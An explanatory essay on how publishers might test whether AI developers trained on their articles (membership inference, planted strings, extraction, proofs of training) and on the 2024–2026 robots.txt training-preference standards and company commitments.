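Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that better tests would not solve the problem. If a newspaper accuses OpenAI of training on its article because the model's loss on that article is low, it has to show that the loss would probably have been higher if OpenAI had left the article out. The test's false positive rate is the probability that a model trained on the same corpus without the article would still test positive. Measuring that rate requires training such models, and outsiders have neither the corpus nor the money to do so.

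The usual comparison texts all have faults. Articles published after the training cutoff differ in date from the suspect articles. A publisher can reduce this difference by comparing articles from just before and just after the cutoff, but the developer may have last crawled the site a year earlier, in which case none of the suspect articles would be in the corpus. Unpublished drafts of the suspect articles are closer in subject, but the final versions are usually more polished and may be easier to predict for that reason.

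Publishing a text also changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained without the books would still predict the published text better than a version about Leo Osborne, because its training data would include reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia entries about Harry Potter. Likewise, other sites may have quoted or paraphrased the flood article.

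The argument is convincing for ordinary text and closed models, but less so when a developer publishes its training recipe. Banaei and colleagues found that an official OLMo 2 run with the same data in a different order was nearly as good a reference as the exact twin. However, OLMo 2's training data is also public, so a newspaper could search it instead of using the test.

### Planted strings and copyright traps

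A publisher can create a valid comparison in advance by planting random data in its pages. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a news site publishes a randomly drawn nine-digit number with each article. A tester later measures how well the model predicts that number, compared with numbers the site could have drawn but didn't.

Suppose the newspaper draws one string from 1,000 candidates and hides it in the flood article's code. If the developer never trained on the string, the model's ranking of it among the candidates is random, so the probability that it lands in the top k is at most k/1,000. If the newspaper decides beforehand to accuse the developer only when the string ranks in the top ten, the false positive rate is at most 1%. The newspaper doesn't have to train another model or know anything about the rest of the corpus.

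A planted string can also help show where the text came from. If the newspaper plants it only after its refusal, a crawl from before the refusal can't contain it. If the newspaper gives each visitor a different string, as Seiden and colleagues did when they traced chatbots' sources, a hit points to a particular visit. A mirror could still have copied the page, but the newspaper would know which visitor's copy had spread.

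The guarantee covers only false accusations. A model may train on the string without learning it well enough for the test to detect it, so a publisher usually has to repeat it many times. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), researchers inserted invented sentences into books and trained a model on them from scratch. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, used strings that happened to be in the training data of the open model BLOOM already. These were hashes, random-looking codes that programmers use to identify files.

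| Text | Model size (parameters) | Times in the training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-length trap sentences | 1.3 billion | 100 | Not detectable |
| Longer trap sequences | 1.3 billion | 1,000 | AUC of 0.75 |
| Hashes in BLOOM's data | 176 billion | At least 90 | Reliably detectable |
| Scientific papers in OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 1 | 6% caught at 1% false positives |
| Scientific papers in OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 4 | 41% caught |
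| Scientific papers in OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 8 | 79% caught |

The results from Banaei and colleagues, in the last three rows, look better than a publisher's would because the team had an almost ideal reference model and about 100 pairs at each level of repetition above one. The trap experiment's abstract describes its AUC of 0.75 as reliable detection, but that figure also deserves caution because Banaei and colleagues had a slightly higher AUC when they caught only 3.8% of documents. Wei and colleagues found that a larger corpus weakens the signal, while a larger model can restore it.

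A newspaper could reach 1,000 repetitions by putting the same string on 1,000 pages. But developers commonly remove duplicates, and a filter for meaningless text might discard the string even sooner. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes planting altered copies of a sequence, which should be harder to remove as duplicates than exact repeats. A developer looking for traps might still find them, remove them and train on the articles.

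Watermarking hides a signal in the choice of words. A secret key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the publisher's software favours words from one of them. Zhang and colleagues report that testers can detect whether a model was trained on such text when as little as 5% of its training text is watermarked. That could help a publisher whose articles make up most of a small fine-tuning set. But 5% of a 10-trillion-token corpus is 500 billion tokens, far more than any newspaper has written.

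None of these designs helps with the flood article itself, which the newspaper published in 2019 without a planted string.

### Testing a whole archive

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference works on language models only when the tester tests many documents together, so that many weak signals can add up to a strong one. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) turns this into a procedure for settling disputes. An author hands over the works they suspect were used in training, and a trusted arbiter, such as a law enforcement agency, obtains the model's word probabilities and tests the whole collection.

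Banaei and colleagues measured how much pooling helps. With their ideal reference, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. With an earlier published version of the model as the reference, they needed 87 pairs. A local newspaper has thousands of articles, which is enough, but it also needs comparable articles that the developer certainly didn't have. Even then, a 5% risk of a false alarm is high for a public accusation.

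Adding more articles does not fix a bad comparison. Most of the text inserted in the experiment came from arXiv, a public archive of scientific papers. Training also made arXiv papers that the researchers had held out more predictable, and this gain was larger than the extra gain from training on a particular paper. When the researchers compared 13 of these unseen papers with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. A newspaper that compared its articles with other kinds of writing might likewise learn only that the model had been trained on a lot of news.

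A publisher could make a fair comparison by commissioning pairs of similar articles and tossing a coin to decide which of each pair to publish. That would be expensive, and other sites could still quote the published articles. Using a random string would be cheaper. With either method, the publisher should test only material published after it refused crawling, because a positive result for the whole archive could come entirely from older articles that its robots.txt had allowed crawlers to collect.

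*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) proposes a method that uses only a model's answers, so a publisher wouldn't need the developer to provide probabilities. The method can fail if the developer trained on fewer than half of the suspect texts, which could easily happen with a newspaper's archive, since Common Crawl copies only part of each site.

### Extracting memorised text

Testers can recover some texts from a model word for word. They give the model the opening of an article and check whether it continues with the rest. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the New York Times showed ChatGPT completing one of the newspaper's reports on American intelligence from its opening.

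A long, exact match is much stronger evidence than a low loss, because a model is very unlikely to produce one by chance. Zhang and colleagues roughly bound that chance by dividing the number of prompts tried by the number of plausible continuations. If each of 50 words had only two plausible choices, there would be about a thousand trillion continuations, and a tester who tried a million prompts would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of an accidental match. The bound assumes that all continuations are equally likely, so it doesn't work for proverbs or legal boilerplate. A correct summary is much weaker evidence than a quotation, since a model can learn a book's plot from its reviews.

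Extraction succeeds for few works, however. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their test ranked as most likely to be training data, of which 713 were. They could not extract any of the 713 with a realistic number of attempts, and even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A failed extraction is therefore almost no evidence that a developer did not use an article.

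Models memorise text more readily when it appears many times in the training data, so extraction works better on song lyrics and widely quoted reports than on a local flood story. But text that appears on hundreds of sites is also the easiest for a developer to obtain without visiting the publisher's own site. A match is therefore much less useful to The New York Times as evidence that GPTBot ignored a Disallow line than as evidence of copying.

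### Proof from the developer

Tests by outsiders are weak partly because the developer holds the data, the training code and the intermediate versions of the model. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) asked how a developer could use these materials to prove what it had trained on. They call a protocol for this a "proof of training data".

In their version, the developer gives a trusted verifier the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The verifier then runs three kinds of checks.

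First, the developer must derive the model's random starting point and the order of its training examples from a digest of the whole dataset. Changing a single character in the dataset would produce a completely different order, so a developer can't easily invent a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

Next, the verifier looks for temporary memorisation. A model's loss on a text dips just after training on it and then gradually rises again. The verifier measures the loss on a sample of the claimed data at successive checkpoints to check whether the loss on each batch dips when the developer claims to have trained on it. This exposes invented checkpoints and batches that the developer only pretended to use.

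Finally, the verifier repeats short stretches of the training that look suspicious and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints. Excluding this retraining, the new checks use about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. The researchers tested the method mainly on GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

A truthful list would show whether the developer trained on the newspaper's flood article, because the verifier could search for it. The protocol is much worse at catching a developer that leaves the article off the list. The verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about, and a few undisclosed documents hardly change the checkpoints. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method "cannot yet detect copyright violations" for this reason. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the data doesn't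 exist when training begins.

Developers may also refuse to show anyone their data and weights. Later researchers have tried to get around this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about secret information without revealing it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes one such system, ZkAudit. The developer first publishes commitments to its dataset and model, which fix their contents without revealing them, and proves that training on the dataset produced the model. Auditors can then request calculations on the hidden data. For example, a newspaper's auditor might ask how many documents came from the newspaper's domain.

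Proving every step of training is still far too slow for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes for each training step of a modest image classifier. *ZKPROV* (2025) tries to avoid this delay by proving that a model is tied to an approved dataset without proving how it was trained.

Liang and colleagues instead prove how a finished model behaves. The developer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them without revealing its weights. Generating the main parts of such a proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof doesn't cover the training data, but it would give outsiders trustworthy loss figures for a closed model, which could be enough to test whether the model was trained on a planted string. The developer would prove the loss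 on the newspaper's string and on the 999 alternatives, which would take about a day and a half at that speed, one at a time.

Other proposals rely on signed records. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed statements that list a model's datasets and their digests and are tied to the exact model file, but the developer could still leave a dataset off the list. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) would add proofs of which batches a developer used, though only for fine-tuning.

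| Method | What the developer reveals | Who receives it | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Data, code and checkpoints | A trusted verifier | Small additions to the data |
| ZkAudit | Commitments and answers to queries | Auditors | How the developer obtained each document |
| zkLLMPoT | The loss on chosen texts | An auditor | The training data |
| Signed statements | Dataset names and digests | Anyone who checks the model file | Anything left off the list |

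Even a complete proof of training would show only what the dataset contained. If a developer copied the flood article from the newspaper's site but recorded a mirror's address as the source, the proof would still pass verification. The newspaper would also need a reliable record of the fetch to show that a crawler had ignored the refusal.

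## 2024–2026: A shared training preference for all crawlers

A newspaper that wants to refuse AI training in robots.txt has had to list each developer's crawler by name, so the file has no rule for developers the newspaper has never heard of. Since 2025, the IETF's AI Preferences (AIPREF) working group has been designing a common way to state how a page may be used after a crawler fetches it. On 30 October 2026, before the group had finished, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a simpler signal that covers only training.

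### Arguments over search and AI answers

The Internet Architecture Board, which advises the IETF, held a workshop in September 2024 on how websites might refuse AI uses, and the working group followed in early 2025. *Short Usage Strings for AI* (2025), an early IETF proposal, covered preferences about both the training of models and their later use.

In July 2025 a design team met for two days and largely accepted the approach in the vocabulary draft, which Paul Keller of Open Future co-edits. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) reports that the chairs saw a reasonable level of consensus, with two issues still open. The aim was to prepare the text for a final call for consensus. But the version that Keller and Thomson published on 19 August 2026 still carried a warning that it did not reflect the group's consensus.

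Cooper, a former chair of the IETF who now directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, writes that the group has nearly settled on a definition of training. Defining search took longer and caused more heated argument, though members have now provisionally agreed on most of a definition. They still disagree about a broader category, which they have discussed under several names, including AI use, inference and grounding.

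Search is hard to define because Google's results page now contains both links and AI-written answers. If "search" included the answers, a newspaper that agreed to appear in search would have agreed to AI Overviews too. Keller and Thomson's August draft limits the term to applications whose main purpose is to pick out pages and send people to them. Each result must link to its source page, and excerpts may only help the reader judge whether the result is relevant. The draft allows an excerpt to be translated or read aloud, but it does not count summarising the page as search.

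The August draft had only two categories, training and search. A newer version had three by mid-September, according to *「検索はOK、学習はNG」をrobots.txtに書く草案* (日高, 2026), an article on a Japanese marketing site. The third is presumably AI answers, since *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (AI観測ラボ, 2026) lists training, AI answers and search as the uses the group is trying to separate. Cooper described the arguments over that category as unresolved in November.

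### What the draft counts as training

Keller and Thomson define AI model training as using an asset, such as a web page or a picture, to "modify the learned parameters of an AI model" that people use to generate synthetic content. The definition covers every stage at which the parameters change, so it includes both fine-tuning a chatbot on the flood article and putting the article in the original corpus. It excludes several other uses.

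| Use of the flood article | Training under the August draft? |
|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning a chatbot on it | Yes |
| Retrieving it to answer a question | No, because the model's parameters stay the same |
| Training a spam filter on it | No, because the filter generates no content |
| Testing a finished model on it | No, because the parameters stay the same |
| Storing it in a public archive | No, although others may later train on the copy |
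| Training on a chatbot's paraphrase of it | Unclear, because the developer uses the paraphrase and not the article |

The definition depends on how people use the model, which a crawler's operator may not know when collecting the page. A company could train a language model to sort complaints and later turn it into a chatbot.

The two August categories also overlap. Permission for search covers training a model on the page if the model and its output are used only in the search application. A language model that only rewrites search queries would meet that condition, but it also generates synthetic text. If a newspaper allows search and refuses training, Keller and Thomson's text doesn't yet settle whether a search company may train such a model on the flood article. They require anyone who adds a category later to resolve such overlaps.

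### Allowed, disallowed and unknown

A developer that reads a site's preferences gets one of three values for each category: allowed, disallowed or unknown. The value is unknown when the site has stated nothing. Certain mistakes by the site also make it unknown, because the draft's sample format accepts only "y" and "n".

Illyes and Thomson let a site put a Content-Usage line in robots.txt, in the HTTP headers sent with a page, or in both, so several statements of preference can apply to the same page. If they conflict and nothing else resolves the conflict, a single refusal outweighs any number of permissions.

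| Statement in robots.txt | Statement in the page's headers | Result for training |
|---|---|---|
| train-ai=n | train-ai=y | Disallowed |
| None | train-ai=y | Allowed |
| train-ai=no | None | Unknown, because "no" is not a valid value |
| None | None | Unknown |

This rule protects a photographer who can attach a refusal to a picture but can't edit the robots.txt file of the site that shows it. It also lets a hosting platform's refusal override a customer's permission for a single page. If Shoptet wrote "train-ai=n" into its shops' robots.txt files, a merchant who wanted one product page in a training corpus would have to change robots.txt, because a header allowing training would not be enough.

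Keller and Thomson let whoever receives a preference decide whether to follow it, and they do not address how anyone might enforce one or what might justify ignoring it. They intend the vocabulary for both countries where a stated preference creates a legal duty and countries where it doesn't, and a technical document that imposed its own duty would not suit either group. The choice is reasonable for a standards body, but it means even a finished standard would give an American newspaper no new right.

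### A robots.txt group that names a use

*Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, by Kevin Kelley, a technical lead for standards at Anthropic, proposes an ordinary robots.txt group with a "policy token" in place of the crawler's name. The token for training is `__usage_ai-training`. Below it, the operator writes the usual Allow and Disallow lines, and the longest matching path takes precedence, as in RFC 9309. These lines apply to training on a page and don't affect whether a crawler may fetch it.

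The newspaper might combine the new group with two older ones:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/

User-agent: Googlebot
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

GPTBot has no group of its own in this file, so it uses the wildcard group.

| Path | May GPTBot fetch it? | May Googlebot fetch it? | Training preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| /news/flood.html | Yes | Yes | Disallowed: only "/" matches |
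| /archive/1987/fire.html | No | Yes, because its own group replaces the wildcard group | Disallowed: only "/" matches |
| /press-kit/history.html | Yes | Yes | Allowed: "/press-kit/" is the longer match |

Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Kelley's draft treats an Allow line as a preference in favour of training. The preference for the press kit is therefore "allowed" rather than "unknown".

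The separate group saves work, as the archive page example shows. Illyes and Thomson's design puts the preference inside each crawler's group. Googlebot reads only its own group, so a refusal of training in the wildcard group would not apply to it. The newspaper would have to repeat the line for Googlebot and every other crawler named in the file. Avoiding this repetition is one of Kelley's stated goals.

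His format also works with much of the software crawlers already use. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, notes that Google's robots.txt parser discards lines it doesn't recognise, which would include a new Content-Usage line. The parser accepts a new name on a line it does recognise, and the token contains only letters, hyphens and underscores, the characters that RFC 9309 permits in a crawler's name.

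The usual lookup changes only for the wildcard group, which Sasson reports can never match the `__usage_ai-training` token. In RFC 9309 the asterisk stands for any crawler without a group of its own, whereas the token names a use rather than a crawler. Letting the asterisk match would also create preferences that nobody had expressed. Operators wrote their wildcard groups to manage crawling, often years before ChatGPT, and a line that kept robots out of an endless calendar would become a statement about training. An ordinary parser returns the wildcard rules when a file lacks the group it is looking for, so developers who reuse one will have to turn off that fallback.

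As a result, no robots.txt file written before the proposal sets a training preference under it, even if the file disallows GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot by name. The disallow rules still apply to the crawlers they name.

### What the four companies promised

None of the four companies had begun to honour the token when they announced their support, and they did not promise the same thing.

| Company | From when | What a refusal will cover | What stays separate |
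|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Early 2027 | Training of future Gemini models, and grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI | Google Search, AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training | Grounding, which has its own setting, and Bing's ordinary results |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | "Foundational generative AI training" | Existing rules for GPTBot and OpenAI's other crawlers |
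| Anthropic | No date, though work has begun | Training as Kelley's draft describes it | Not announced |

OpenAI's wording comes from its announcement, *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, which doesn't define "foundational". A narrow reading of the word could exclude fine-tuning, which the IETF definition includes. OpenAI promised further details when it implements the signal. Sasson found nothing in the announcement or OpenAI's crawler documentation that settles which rule applies if a site refuses training through the token but allows GPTBot.

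John Mueller of Google says in a post quoted in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) that the company will treat a refusal as if the site had disallowed Google-Extended, unless its robots.txt file mentions Google-Extended itself. Google-Extended controls both training and grounding, so a newspaper that refuses training through the shared token will also disappear from the sources Gemini Apps uses for its answers. It can return by explicitly allowing Google-Extended, but that would apparently also reopen its articles to Gemini training.

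Microsoft separated AI training from search grounding. According to *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026), a publisher will be able to keep its articles out of training while Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, continues to cite them. A middle setting allows grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in Web IQ, the grounding service it sells to other businesses. *Microsoft gibt die Agenten-Suche Web IQ für Azure-Kunden frei* (Dobler, 2026) reports that Microsoft opened Web IQ to all Azure cloud customers in November, more than two months before that setting takes effect.

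Sasson reports that Microsoft will let a tag or header on a single page override robots.txt. This departs from the working group's rule for conflicting preferences. If the newspaper's robots.txt refuses training but one page's tag allows it, the result for that page is "disallowed" under Keller and Thomson's method and "allowed" under Microsoft's.

Microsoft is also retiring the older NoArchive and NoCache tags, which sites have used to limit its AI products. Its announcement set four dates.

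| Date | Change at Microsoft |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | Sites still using the old tags can set a temporary grounding preference in Bing Webmaster Tools |
| 1 February 2027 | Microsoft begins to honour the new preferences as it crawls |
| 1 March 2027 | The old tags stop limiting training and grounding |
| 30 September 2027 | The temporary preferences expire |

Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, dates the end of the old tags to 1 February, but Schwartz, Rijo and Sasson all give 1 March.

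Sasson reports that once Microsoft detects either of its new preferences anywhere on a site, it will disregard all the old tags there and allow grounding by default. The shared token is one way to state the training preference, so a newspaper that adds only that token to robots.txt could refuse training but also open its NoArchive pages to AI answers. The newspaper can avoid this by setting its grounding preferences first.

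Meta has not committed to the token. Abu-Fadel reports that its spokesman Andy Stone, in a post on X, endorsed only the general idea that publishers should be able to state how others may use their content. At the end of November, Phillips (2026), in *One Signal, Three Decisions*, still described the proposal as one individual's draft with no means of enforcement.

### The case for one line

Long lists of crawler names produce accidental gaps, as Longpre and colleagues suspected when they found that many sites refused OpenAI but not Cohere or Meta. A single group would prevent much of that error and would also cover crawlers that companies have yet to launch. Cooper, who criticises other parts of the plan, calls this its key value. However, the group would cover only participants' crawlers, and neither Cohere nor Meta is among the four participants.

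A preference about training can also apply to developers that don't crawl the site themselves. A rule for GPTBot applies only to that crawler, so it doesn't cover a developer that downloads the flood article from Common Crawl. A refusal of training applies however the developer got the copy, provided that it looks up the newspaper's robots.txt.

Google argues that the token fits the European Code of Practice, because the Code recognises robots.txt as a main way to express machine-readable preferences. This is plausible but not conclusive, since signatories promised to follow robots.txt as described in RFC 9309, which has rules only for groups that address crawlers. A European court might more readily accept the token as a rights reservation, because it is machine-readable and identifies the use that the site refuses. Advocate General Szpunar has already accepted Google-Extended, another name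 that does not correspond to a separate crawler.

### Adoption before review

Alex Springer, technical lead at SPUR, a coalition that works on standards for publishers, called the companies' decision to back a draft before the IETF had reviewed it "the antithesis" of the standards process. The IETF's page supports the factual part of this complaint, describing the draft as "not endorsed by the IETF" and without formal standing. Cooper points out that people submit more than 1,000 such individual drafts a year. The working group had already adopted two others, the vocabulary and the Content-Usage design. It may adopt Kelley's, merge it into the Content-Usage design, or do neither.

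Formal status may matter little once the largest companies read the token and sites begin to use it. Robots.txt spread for 28 years without an IETF standard. But the 1994 convention came from open discussion on a mailing list of server administrators and robot authors, whereas this time four crawler operators announced their choice on the day the draft appeared. If a million sites add the token in 2027, the working group will find it hard to choose anything incompatible, whatever its publisher members prefer. Cooper adds that OpenAI has contributed little to the working group, although the company's announcement refers to "continued participation".

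Early support from the companies that receive the signal still has some value, because ACAP and Do Not Track both failed when recipients would not honour them. The proposal also uses the working group's definition of training, so the companies bypassed the group more on the signal's format than on its meaning.

### What a missing line means

Springer also objects that the draft, as he reads it, permits training unless a publisher opts out. The text is more neutral. According to Sasson, Kelley treats a file without the new group as stating no preference. Keller and Thomson call this value "unknown" and take no position on what a developer should do with it.

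Springer is nevertheless right about the practical effect. Developers already train on pages whose owners have said nothing, and neither Google nor OpenAI offered to stop when it announced its support. A neutral draft leaves the choice of default to the companies that gain from treating silence as permission. But if developers trained only on pages whose owners had written an Allow line, they would exclude most of the web, including the many sites whose owners don't mind. A crawler can't distinguish those owners from the ones who have never heard of robots.txt.

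A site that refuses training on part of its content should also state its preference for the rest. Under RFC 9309, crawlers may access any path that no rule matches, and a developer might likewise assume that a token group mentioning only /archive/ permits training on everything else. Starting with "Disallow: /" and listing exceptions, as Kelley does in his example, avoids this ambiguity.

### The uses it leaves out

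The token has no counterpart for search or for AI answers. Cooper finds the lack of one for search notable because Google and Microsoft, which together run almost the entire web search market, could have made "search: yes; AI training: no" easy to declare. A site can already come close to that by leaving Googlebot open and refusing training through the token. But it can't add one more line to accept links and refuse AI summaries everywhere.

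A search token built on the August definition would not achieve this either, because that definition excludes summaries. A newspaper that allowed search would leave its preference about summaries unknown. To state that preference, it would need the category on which the working group has not agreed, so the lack of a signal for AI answers is the more serious gap. Abu-Fadel, citing an explainer in the trade publication Digiday, adds that real-time retrieval has become an important part of some licensing deals. A publisher may now care more about AI answers that replace visits to its site than about training.

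Google replies that sites can benefit from the agreed definition of training while discussions about the rest continue. That is a fair reason to start with training, given that the group has spent nearly two years on the vocabulary. Kelley describes a format with one token per purpose, so a token for grounding could be added. But the companies would have to support it, and Google instead plans to tie grounding to training.

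### Data from other suppliers

Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer at Raptive, which manages advertising for independent publishers, called the token "window dressing". He noted that the companies had not promised to stop buying material from third-party scrapers or using sources such as Common Crawl, and OpenAI's announcement indeed doesn't mention data from other suppliers. OpenAI has separately said that it takes steps to apply refusals of GPTBot to public web datasets, but it hasn't said whether it will treat the shared token the same way. A developer could find the token in Common Crawl's archived robots.txt files, but pages bought from a scraper may come without a robots.txt file.

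Another weakness is the copies that crawlers made before a site added the token. Microsoft will apply the new preferences as it crawls, and Illyes and Thomson's design is not retroactive. If the other companies do the same, a refusal written in 2027 will not remove the 2019 copy of the flood article. Bannister still thinks the token is worth having, as "one other arrow to put in your quiver".

Abu-Fadel also reports that ScalePost, a firm that tracks AI traffic, counted roughly a billion requests from the four companies' crawlers to more than 50 publisher properties in 30 days. Of these, 0.15%, or about 1.5 million, were for robots.txt, which is close to 1,000 a day for each property. As a group, the crawlers therefore read the file far more often than RFC 9309's 24-hour limit requires, so the small share doesn't show that they will seldom see the new line. Because this is an average, it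 doesn't rule out that one of the crawlers never reads the file.

Publishers will find it harder to tell whether a company has obeyed the shared token because, as Sasson notes, a crawler that respects it may still fetch the page. The server log will look the same whether OpenAI discards the article or trains on it, so the newspaper has good reason to keep its GPTBot rule when it adds the new group.
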